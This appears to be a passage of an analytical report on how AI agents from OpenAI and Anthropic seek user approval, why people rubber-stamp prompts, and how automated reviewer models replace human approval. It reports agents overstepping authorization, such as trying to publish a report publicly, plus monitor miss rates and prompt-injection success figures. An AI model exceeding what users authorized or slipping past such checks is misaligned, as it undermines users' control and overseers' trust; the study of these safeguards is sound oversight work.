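| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91.0% | 91.0% | 89% |

The older agents scored a little lower in July than at their own releases, so OpenAI had probably changed the test. OpenAI also called the 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the failures were errors in the test itself. If those errors affected all three agents equally, ChatGPT agent was still slightly worse at asking for confirmation than the version of Operator it replaced. It was clearly worse at refusing tasks such as transfers between accounts, even though it had more tools and a larger audience.

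ChatGPT agent did much better on the actions that OpenAI considered critical. It asked for approval in 100.0% of cases before completing a financial transaction or editing permissions, such as those on a shared document, and in 99.9% of cases before sending a high-stakes message. The o3 version of Operator had also asked before every financial transaction in its test. So most of the missed confirmations involved less serious actions, as a developer would prefer. But it isn't always obvious which actions are serious, since an ordinary email can do a lot of damage if it goes to the wrong person.

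### What recall leaves out

Confirmation recall measures whether the agent asks for confirmation, but not whether the user notices a mistake. Even if an agent has perfect recall, its prompts don't protect a user who approves everything without reading.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the agent's recall and *c* the share of mistakes that users catch when the agent asks. Confirmations then prevent a share *r* × *c* of the mistakes made in actions that need approval. Suppose an agent would make five such mistakes in 100 tasks, and its recall is 92%:

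- If users catch every mistake they are asked about, 0.4 mistakes get through, a reduction of 92%.
- If users catch half of them, 2.7 mistakes get through, a reduction of 46%.

OpenAI's estimate of a 90% reduction is close to its recall figure of 92%. This suggests that OpenAI assumed users would catch nearly every mistake, although it did not explain its calculation. Testing the model alone can't determine *c*, because it depends on the users.

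Recall also leaves out unnecessary requests. An agent that asked before every click would have a recall of 100%, but most people would soon stop using it or stop reading its prompts. Judging whether an agent asks at the right times also requires precision, the share of its requests that were needed. OpenAI reported only recall for its confirmation tests.

Small gaps in recall add up over a long task. If an agent takes ten actions that each need approval, and asks 92% of the time, it has about a 57% chance of taking at least one without asking. This assumes the misses are independent, but they may cluster in certain kinds of task. The 92% was an average over 20 categories, so Operator may have asked almost every time in some and much less often in others.

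### Coding agents asked about almost everything

Developers of coding agents had the software around the model stop at certain types of action, rather than training the model to judge which actions were risky. For example, Claude Code originally required approval for every command and file change by default.

Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, describe asking Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a failing test. Kiro asked for approval before running the tests, again before editing the file and again before rerunning the tests. Each request "made sense on its own", they wrote, but on longer tasks the interruptions added up. Many users turned on a setting that let Kiro run its tools without asking.

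The main advantage of a fixed rule is that the software can reliably intercept every command, even when the model has not detected a danger. If OpenAI's confirmation test measured an agent that worked this way, the agent's recall should be close to 100% for the actions the rule covers.

But a fixed rule of this kind depends little on how serious an action is or how easily the user can undo it. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so they can reverse a bad edit in seconds. Operator's policy would not have required approval for many of these edits. Some commands, however, can delete a database. If a coding agent asks for approval in the same way for both, users will find it harder to spot the requests that matter. This is one reason developers later turned to automated checks.

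Operator's users saw fewer prompts, and each was more likely to involve something important, but they had to trust the model to recognize when a prompt was needed. Neither approach is better in every case, and OpenAI has since combined them.

### From Operator to dots

Watch mode and confirmation prompts both depend on the user being nearby. By 2026, OpenAI was selling agents that often worked without the user nearby. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced one such product in April, and dots followed in September. A dot can keep working between conversations, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

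According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for enterprise and business*, workspace agents ask for approval by default before every "write action", such as sending, editing, posting or deleting something in a connected app. For some apps, the people who set up an agent can change this to "Never ask" or choose which actions need approval. OpenAI advises them to keep requiring approval in risky workflows.

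The default makes most sense when someone is there to answer. An agent updating a sales database overnight will presumably stop at the first change and wait until morning. The customer has a good reason to choose "Never ask", but by doing so gives up the chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect.

With dots, OpenAI kept approval for some actions but changed how it works. The table compares its three main consumer agents:

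| Situation | Operator, January 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Dots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying something | Asks first | Asks first | Asks first, with a security check if the user pays through ChatGPT Wallet |
| Signing in to a website | User takes over and types the password | User logs in when the agent prompts them | User approves a saved login or types the password into a form |
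| Transferring money | Refuses | Refuses | User takes over |
| Working on sensitive sites | Watch mode | Watch mode | Unclear |

#### Approving access

A new dot asks for access before it asks about particular actions. In *OpenAI's Dots*, a first look for the technology site MacStories, Voorhees found that a dot starts with its own virtual computer and no access to anything else, then asks for permission to use other tools as tasks require them. Voorhees thought the requests came at a natural pace and did not become annoying.

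Asking users to grant access takes far fewer prompts than asking them to approve every action. But when users grant access, they usually don't know everything the agent will do with it. Someone who lets a dot use their email to find a flight booking may not think about the messages it could send from the same account next month. A confirmation prompt at least gives the user a specific action to judge.

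Users can set some limits of their own. OpenAI lists "Custom Rules" among the safeguards in dots, which let users set preferences about how a dot acts, along with a separate check before it acts. Users can also make a dot ask before it opens each new website, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's help pages. Another option lets it open sites without asking, but OpenAI advises against it.

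#### Signing in

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI began letting dots sign in to some websites with saved passwords. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that the passwords can come from ChatGPT's own password manager or from 1Password, a separate product. With 1Password, the user picks the saved login, checks the website's address and approves. The password then goes to the website without being shown to the AI model. Users can also type a password into a form that hides it from the model.

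This is more convenient than Operator's takeover mode and still protects the password. But Xcelcor points out that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so the user approves the login once rather than at every visit. A session could last an hour or several months, depending on the website. The user can sign the dot out sooner by clearing the site's cookies in the settings. The pause button stops the dot but may not end its sessions.

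#### Payments, bookings and transfers

OpenAI's help pages say that it designed dots to ask before making a payment or booking. For the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, the user has to do the step by hand. This is more permissive than Operator, which refused banking tasks such as money transfers. A dot could perhaps find the right invoice and open the bank's website before handing over to the user.

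It is less certain whether dots ask before sending emails. OpenAI trained both Operator and ChatGPT agent to do so, but Xcelcor's summary lists only payments and bookings as actions that dots ask about. Whether they ask about emails may depend on the permissions and rules each user has set.

Purchases now have a stronger safeguard. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced that agents can pay without access to the user's card details and that every purchase requires a security check. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The agent gets a payment token instead of the card number.

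Operator asked before a purchase because OpenAI had trained it to. With Wallet, the payment system requires the user's approval, so a dot that failed to ask should be unable to pay. This is closer to the fixed rules of coding agents, but OpenAI applies it only to purchases, which matter and which most people make a few times a day at most. It is probably the best designed control in this section. The user can still approve shoes in the wrong size without noticing, and the control only covers purchases through Wallet. A dot that has signed in to a shop with a stored credit card might be able to buy something without Wallet, and the user would then depend on the dot's training again.

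OpenAI plans to change the approvals. According to Steele, the company expects users to delegate more of their purchasing over time and aims to give agents more control. OpenAI opened Wallet to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States on November 13, 2026, and to Plus subscribers there less than three weeks later.

#### Whether watch mode survives

It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses watch mode. When it applied watch mode to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI said it might revisit the decision as it improved other safeguards and learned from the product's use. It has since marked its launch post for ChatGPT agent as outdated. Xcelcor's summary of the help pages for dots covers approvals, takeovers and website settings, but mentions no sites where the user has to keep watching.

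Requiring users to watch everything an agent does would defeat the purpose of one that works between conversations. OpenAI could still require it on a few websites, such as banks, and the rule that users must make money transfers themselves has a similar effect at the riskiest step. For the rest of a dot's work, users have an Activity view, which lists current and past tasks and shows each step of a task they select. Xcelcor recommends opening it once a week, so a user who follows that advice might not discover a message sent to the wrong person until days later.

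## How well people review what they approve

Confirmation prompts depend on users noticing the agent's mistakes. OpenAI's tests of Operator did not measure how often users notice them, and most of the evidence comes from coding agents, whose users see far more prompts than users of other agents do.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people have to answer so many safety prompts, most of them for harmless actions, that they stop looking closely at what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described it in March 2026 as a side effect of asking for approval before every command.

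People had trouble reviewing prompts before AI agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which phone users paid little attention to Android's permission requests and often misunderstood them. Other studies found that people notice a security warning less each time it appears, an effect called habituation.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarizes findings from automation research that people monitor a reliable system less closely and may show automation bias, accepting its recommendations without looking for other evidence. An agent's prompts encourage both tendencies because they repeat constantly and come from a system that is usually right.

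Some loss of attention is reasonable, although a harmful request can look much like the harmless ones before it. Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and reading each one closely would use up much of the time the agent saves. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that constant approvals defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

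### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. It acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but thought such a high rate suggested that many users were approving prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well people review what they approve. If one request in 200 is harmful, a user who refuses only the harmful ones will approve 99.5% of requests, and a user who never reads them will approve 100%. Users also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different approach, so users who refuse 3% of requests could be catching all the harmful ones or none of them.

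The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with more detailed data in *Habituation at the Gate*. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest ones. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

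Yu and colleagues thought habituation was the most likely explanation, but they did not measure whether the agents' code had improved. If it had, reviewers would have been right to approve more of it with fewer comments.

### Turning the prompts off

Users' settings show more clearly how they feel about the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. That figure includes people who did so only once, so it doesn't mean most users work without prompts. But 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Users weren't reviewing commands in advance in those sessions, and the 97% approval rate doesn't cover them.

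Other users kept the prompts but made large exceptions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules that were almost as permissive, such as one allowing any Python command, since a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

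People turn off more prompts as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports figures from an earlier Anthropic study, in which users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, note that experienced users in that study also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, rather than becoming careless.

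Turning prompts off can still lead to damaged files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. Because all the reports involve damage, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

### The experiment with a dangerous command

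Usage records can't show how users respond to dangerous requests, because such requests are rare and nobody labels them. Anthropic therefore planted dangerous requests in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no harm.

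Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command and 910 approved it. Auto mode's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With this many testers, chance is unlikely to have moved the overall result by more than about two percentage points. The decline during sessions is less certain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but part of it could come from differences between testers, since those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

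A bigger limitation is that the testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so they had little to lose if something broke. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may have recognized the command as dangerous and approved it anyway because it could only damage a test environment. The experiment can't distinguish these testers from those who never read the command.

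Other features of the study could have made people seem better at reviewing commands than they usually are. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The command was also clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes are subtle, such as deleting the right kind of file in the wrong folder.

It's also unclear how closely the testers resembled Claude Code's customers. Anthropic's text described them as professional testers, while a chart caption that Willison quoted called them "paid developers". Either way, they were paid to do tasks they had not chosen, and may have wanted to finish quickly.

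Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, where it needed to show that customers would lose little by giving up manual approval. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a companion post on Anthropic's site, called human review of every command "the bottleneck" in long sessions.

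The figure can still be accurate despite that interest, and it is more credible because an outside vendor recorded the approvals. But 13.6% is best read as how often testers refuse a dangerous command when little is at stake. Developers working on code they care about could refuse considerably more often.

### What independent studies found

An independently funded experiment found much better results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The 34 participants in one group each had to approve or refuse 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the agent had been asked to do, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

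The participants refused 59.6% of these seven actions, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved. There were only 18 prompts, so participants had little time to tire, and they should have refused more than a third of them. In ordinary use of a coding agent, people may approve hundreds of harmless requests between two that they should refuse.

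The two experiments also tested different kinds of mistake. Approving something outside the assigned task isn't always an error, since a user may be glad the agent thought of it. In Yan's experiment, 88% of this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. They refused about 68% of the other actions outside the task, such as reading private messages and deleting the timesheet, and approved the rest.

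Another 35 participants first set a rule of "always allow", "always ask" or "never allow" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. The groups didn't see the same set of prompts, so the comparison is imperfect. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that people read prompts more carefully when there are somewhat fewer. Participants reported feeling in control with every system, including the one that protected them least.

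#### What developers say they do

Surveys suggest that many developers know they don't read every request they approve. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, and about a third said they had become less careful over time. The share who don't read carefully may be higher than reported, since people don't always notice or admit that they have stopped paying attention.

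About 77% of them also said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. That strategy depends on people reliably noticing which requests are risky, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved one that was plainly dangerous.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. A careful code reviewer can therefore miss harm that never shows up in the code, such as a command that exposes a password.

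In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show what caused the gap, but it gives reason to doubt that publicizing incidents will make users read confirmation prompts.

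#### Missing errors in finished work

People also overlook errors when they have time to examine what an agent has produced. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

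Beginners in Python, the language used in the tasks, fixed 17% of the hidden defects, while advanced Python programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the result needs repeating with a larger group. If it holds up, occasional visible failures won't keep users attentive through hundreds of prompts.

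### How many mistakes get through

These results suggest values for *c*, the share of mistakes that users catch when an agent asks for confirmation. With recall *r*, the share of mistakes that remain is 1 − *rc*. The table uses Operator's original recall of 92%.

| Where the value of *c* comes from | Share of mistakes the user catches | Share of mistakes left |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect user | 100% | 8% |
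| Yan's participants, approving each action | 59.6% | About 45% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | About 87% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | About 95% |

The values of *r* and *c* come from different products and tasks, so the table doesn't estimate how many mistakes got past Operator's users. OpenAI measured recall on a browsing agent that prompted users about purchases and emails, while Anthropic's testers used a coding agent that prompted them about commands. Operator's users probably caught more than 13.6% of mistakes, because they saw fewer prompts and a purchase is easier to judge than a shell command.

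If users behaved like Anthropic's testers, though, confirmations would have cut the risk from mistakes by about 13%, far less than the 90% OpenAI estimated.

The calculation also shows that better review by users would help more than more frequent requests for confirmation. If users catch 13.6% of mistakes, an agent that asks every time instead of 92% of the time lowers the share of mistakes that go uncaught by only about one percentage point. If users caught half of the mistakes, that share would fall from 87% to 54%, even with the agent still asking 92% of the time. Developers have published a good deal about how often agents ask, but very little about how often users catch mistakes.

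### Why people push back on plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users rejected 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for individual permission requests.

Attention may not explain the whole difference. A plan involves many choices that a user might dislike, such as which approach to take, so plans probably deserve rejection more often than commands do. A user who rejects a plan also hasn't necessarily spotted a danger. Still, the rejections show that people who approve nearly every command will object when an agent asks them something they can answer.

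A plan is easier to review than a command because it describes the work in terms of what the user wanted, which the user is best placed to judge. To review a command, the user must first work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of the 290 reports of damage.

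Developers' accounts also suggest they mostly watch for misunderstandings. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they did part of their oversight before the agent acted, by setting limits and planning the work with it.

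#### Better prompts

Describing an action's effects along with the command would improve confirmation prompts. For instance, a prompt could show that a command will delete 340 files outside the project folder and that no backup exists. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether the user can undo an action, and requiring extra confirmation when they can't. Where possible, ordinary software, rather than the agent, should work out the effects.

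Developers could also have the agent ask the user before departing from the plan they approved. Among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested, 59% wanted it to check in at such moments, compared with 34% of the others. These prompts would be rarer, and each would tell the user something new. Approving a plan can't entirely replace prompts for individual actions, since an agent can broadly follow the plan while doing something harmful along the way.

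A third change would let users specify what they are refusing. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that they had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The developer couldn't tell whether that approach respected the earlier refusals. A prompt could offer separate options for "don't run this command" and "don't touch these files in any way".

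#### Clearer displays can mislead

Plans and summaries can also reassure people when they shouldn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Microsoft's computer-use agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, the agent had failed to find the youth ticket price and estimated it instead, and only half of the affected participants noticed the estimate.

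In the second study, participants used different summaries of the agent's work to judge whether its finished answers were right. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed between summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A plan could mislead users in the same way, because an agent may carry out sensible steps incorrectly.

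For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

A developer that redesigns its prompts would therefore need to plant some bad requests, as Anthropic did, and count how many users refuse them, preferably while the users are working on something they care about. It can't rely on users saying that the new prompts are clearer.

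## Replacing human approval with automated checks

If people approve most dangerous commands, a developer can try to make them more attentive or rely less on their approval. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began relying less on human approval by having a second AI system approve actions. Anthropic calls its version for Claude Code auto mode, and OpenAI calls its version for Codex Auto-review.

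With either automated check, the user gets a prompt only in unusual cases. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the second model "reviews actions instead of you".

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic designed its check mainly to catch two kinds of mistake. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a password it happened to find. The second is misjudging the effects of an action, such as deleting something shared that the agent assumes is its own. The check can also block actions that result from prompt injection.

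In one of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its log of real incidents, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code). Claude lists the branches on the team's server and prepares to delete those that match a pattern. The check compares this action with what the user wrote and blocks it because the request was vague, the deletion would be hard to undo, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

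Claude can read and search files, and edit those inside the project, without triggering the check, because reading changes nothing and programmers can usually reverse an edit. The check applies to actions that could do more damage, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The check started with more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, running code from untrusted sources, and skipping the reviews that protect systems other people use. Anthropic later added a category of actions that the check is designed never to approve, including sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

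While it is on, auto mode also suspends the user's broadest permission rules, such as one that allows any Python command. This restores a review that many users had removed.

The task usually continues after a block. Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed, or asks the user. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

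If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. When Claude Code runs in a script with nobody to ask, the session ends instead.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where by default it can edit files and run commands but can't use the internet. It needs approval to go beyond these limits. Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of a person, and that agent decides whether to allow the action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

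Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrated the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- Codex took 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, where no approval was necessary.
- It asked to go beyond the sandbox for the other 720, and Auto-review approved 713 of these.
- Auto-review refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of them and stopped to ask the user about three.

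A user approving actions by hand would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. The ratio depends on the work and on how restrictive the sandbox is.

Auto-review approved 99% of requests, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users. In a separate test, it refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly all requests and still refuse most of those it should, which is another reason not to treat a high approval rate as proof of careless review.

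Codex also stops its current work if Auto-review refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed. Users can approve a refused action for one retry, but Auto-review checks the retry too and can refuse it again.

### From coding to other work

Anthropic and OpenAI set different defaults. Auto mode has been the default in Claude Code for most individual and Team subscribers since August 2026. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommended manual approval for most tasks, and users of the ChatGPT desktop app had to turn on Auto-review in the settings before they could select it.

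In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps, which brought automated checks to people who use Claude for work other than programming. Anthropic's published test results cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check works on actions such as emailing a client or changing a shared calendar. Many of these actions are also harder to reverse than a code edit.

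OpenAI's dots also have an automated check. When OpenAI launched them, it promised to keep "important decisions in your hands", and the check seems to work alongside the approvals and takeovers that dots still require for payments and transfers. This is more cautious than auto mode, where the check replaces most of the user's approvals.

### The check and the testers compared

Anthropic's most striking evidence comes from the experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command. Anthropic tried its automated check on the same commands. The four groups in the table follow from the totals it published:

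| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check blocked 89.0% of the commands. Also requiring the tester's approval would have blocked six more, for a total of 943, or 89.6%.

The testers were least useful on the commands that the check allowed, where their review mattered most. They refused only 5% of these, compared with about 15% of the commands that the check blocked. Perhaps the commands it allowed also looked less alarming to people. If people and automated checks tend to miss the same things, combining them gives less protection than their separate scores suggest.

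But the experiment can't show that human review adds almost nothing in general, because the testers had little to lose. If more careful reviewers had caught half of the 116 commands that the check allowed, the total caught would have risen to 995, and the share getting through would have fallen from 11% to 5.5%. For a company whose agents can reach its customer database, halving the risk could justify many interruptions.

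The experiment also tested only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had tested for this problem in March on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. So the high score doesn't come from blocking everything, although Anthropic changed the check between the two tests.

### Harm in real sessions

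Because experiments with planted commands don't show what happens when people do their own work, Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least seven out of ten, as did deleting rows from a database a business was using.

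These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often sessions in general go wrong. They also don't show which mode was more likely to go wrong, unless the safety systems flagged both kinds of session equally often. Anthropic did not give the flagging rates. If the systems flagged, for example, 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have been found in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer.

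Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Anthropic had warned that it was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Users who followed this advice would have kept manual approval for the work where serious harm was most likely, making manual approval look worse than it was.

This may not fully explain the gap, which appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, including harm unconnected with high-stakes systems. Auto mode sessions may also have been longer, giving Claude more chances to do damage. The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode caused a large increase in harm, but it is weak evidence that auto mode cut harm by more than half.

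### Seventeen percent of real overreach

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorized. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine. This was Anthropic's least favorable figure, and the company called it "the honest number". With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly have been between about 9% and 30%.

The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and the check might do better or worse on those cases. The sample also can't show how the check compares with human reviewers, because people had caught every case in it, some only after the damage was done.

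In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which doesn't clearly give Claude permission to overwrite the record of earlier work. Anthropic tried rewriting the check's instructions, but every revision did more harm than good.

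This kind of mistake matters because a user would rarely make it. People may not understand what a command does, but they usually know what they meant by their request. The check can analyze a complicated command in seconds, but it has to infer what the user wants from a few written messages.

### Tests by outside organizations

Anthropic also let Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, test the check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. It also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic, so Anthropic had done more than teach it to recognize known attacks.

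In a second test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But even with no check at all, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The test is good evidence that those models were hard to hijack, but it shows little about how well the check works, because there were so few successful attacks for it to prevent.

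In results published by Anthropic, attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access to the computer, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, OpenAI's automated check, turned on. Auto-review therefore seems to have stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so this figure may be out of date.

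### The case for replacing tired reviewers

Supporters of automated checks need to show only that the checks, even if imperfect, protect users better than what those users were doing before, and whether the checks do so depends on the user.

An automated check that misses 17% of overreach is still a large improvement for people who used to bypass permission prompts altogether. It probably also helps people who clicked "approve" by reflex, because their attention gets worse as prompts accumulate, while the check blocked about the same share of dangerous commands regardless of session length.

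The case for automated checks is weakest for people who read each request carefully. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for them, because it would replace their own judgment with a system that sometimes makes mistakes. Surveys suggest that this group is smaller than developers would like to think, but it probably includes many of the people responsible for important systems.

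Trębacz and colleagues also argued that because OpenAI trains the main agent to complete tasks, the agent has a reason to treat a request for approval as an obstacle. A second system that only judges the request doesn't have this incentive. Separating the two jobs also makes the check easier to test and improve, because a company can run the same check on thousands of recorded actions but couldn't ask its customers to review that many.

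Automated checks also have a commercial advantage. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At Nuro, a company developing self-driving technology, the engineer Kai Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes waiting in the morning. If the agent had stopped for approval soon after starting, it would have done very little overnight. This gives developers a reason to prefer automated checks even where the safety evidence is thin, though customers also benefit.

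### The user no longer decides

Even a very accurate automated check changes who makes the decision. In manual mode, the user approves or rejects a particular action, whereas in auto mode a model decides whether the user's instruction covers it. The model's decision may match the one the user would have made, but it is a prediction of the user's consent.

People can reasonably delegate decisions in this way, as a manager does with an assistant, but it matters whether they chose to. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) described turning auto mode on in June, knowing what it did and accepting that any bad result would be his own fault. He thought the new default was different because many people who start in auto mode have never made that decision. They can switch out of it with a keyboard shortcut, but only if they know the setting exists.

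### The developer checks its own agent

Anthropic and OpenAI each supply both the agent and the system that reviews it. When Anthropic's auto mode launched, the check ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the two models customers could choose for the agent. Customers who chose it had one copy of the model reviewing another. If the agent overlooks the fact that other people depend on a database, the check may overlook it too.

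Anthropic reduced this risk by hiding the agent's explanations of its actions from the check, so that they can't sway it toward a bad decision. This helps when the agent's reasoning is wrong, but not when both copies of the model lack the necessary information.

The developer also decides how cautious the check should be. In Anthropic's check, a fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower review then releases those it classifies as safe. In the March tests, the slower review reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it increased the share of real overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted that increase in exchange for far fewer pointless interruptions.

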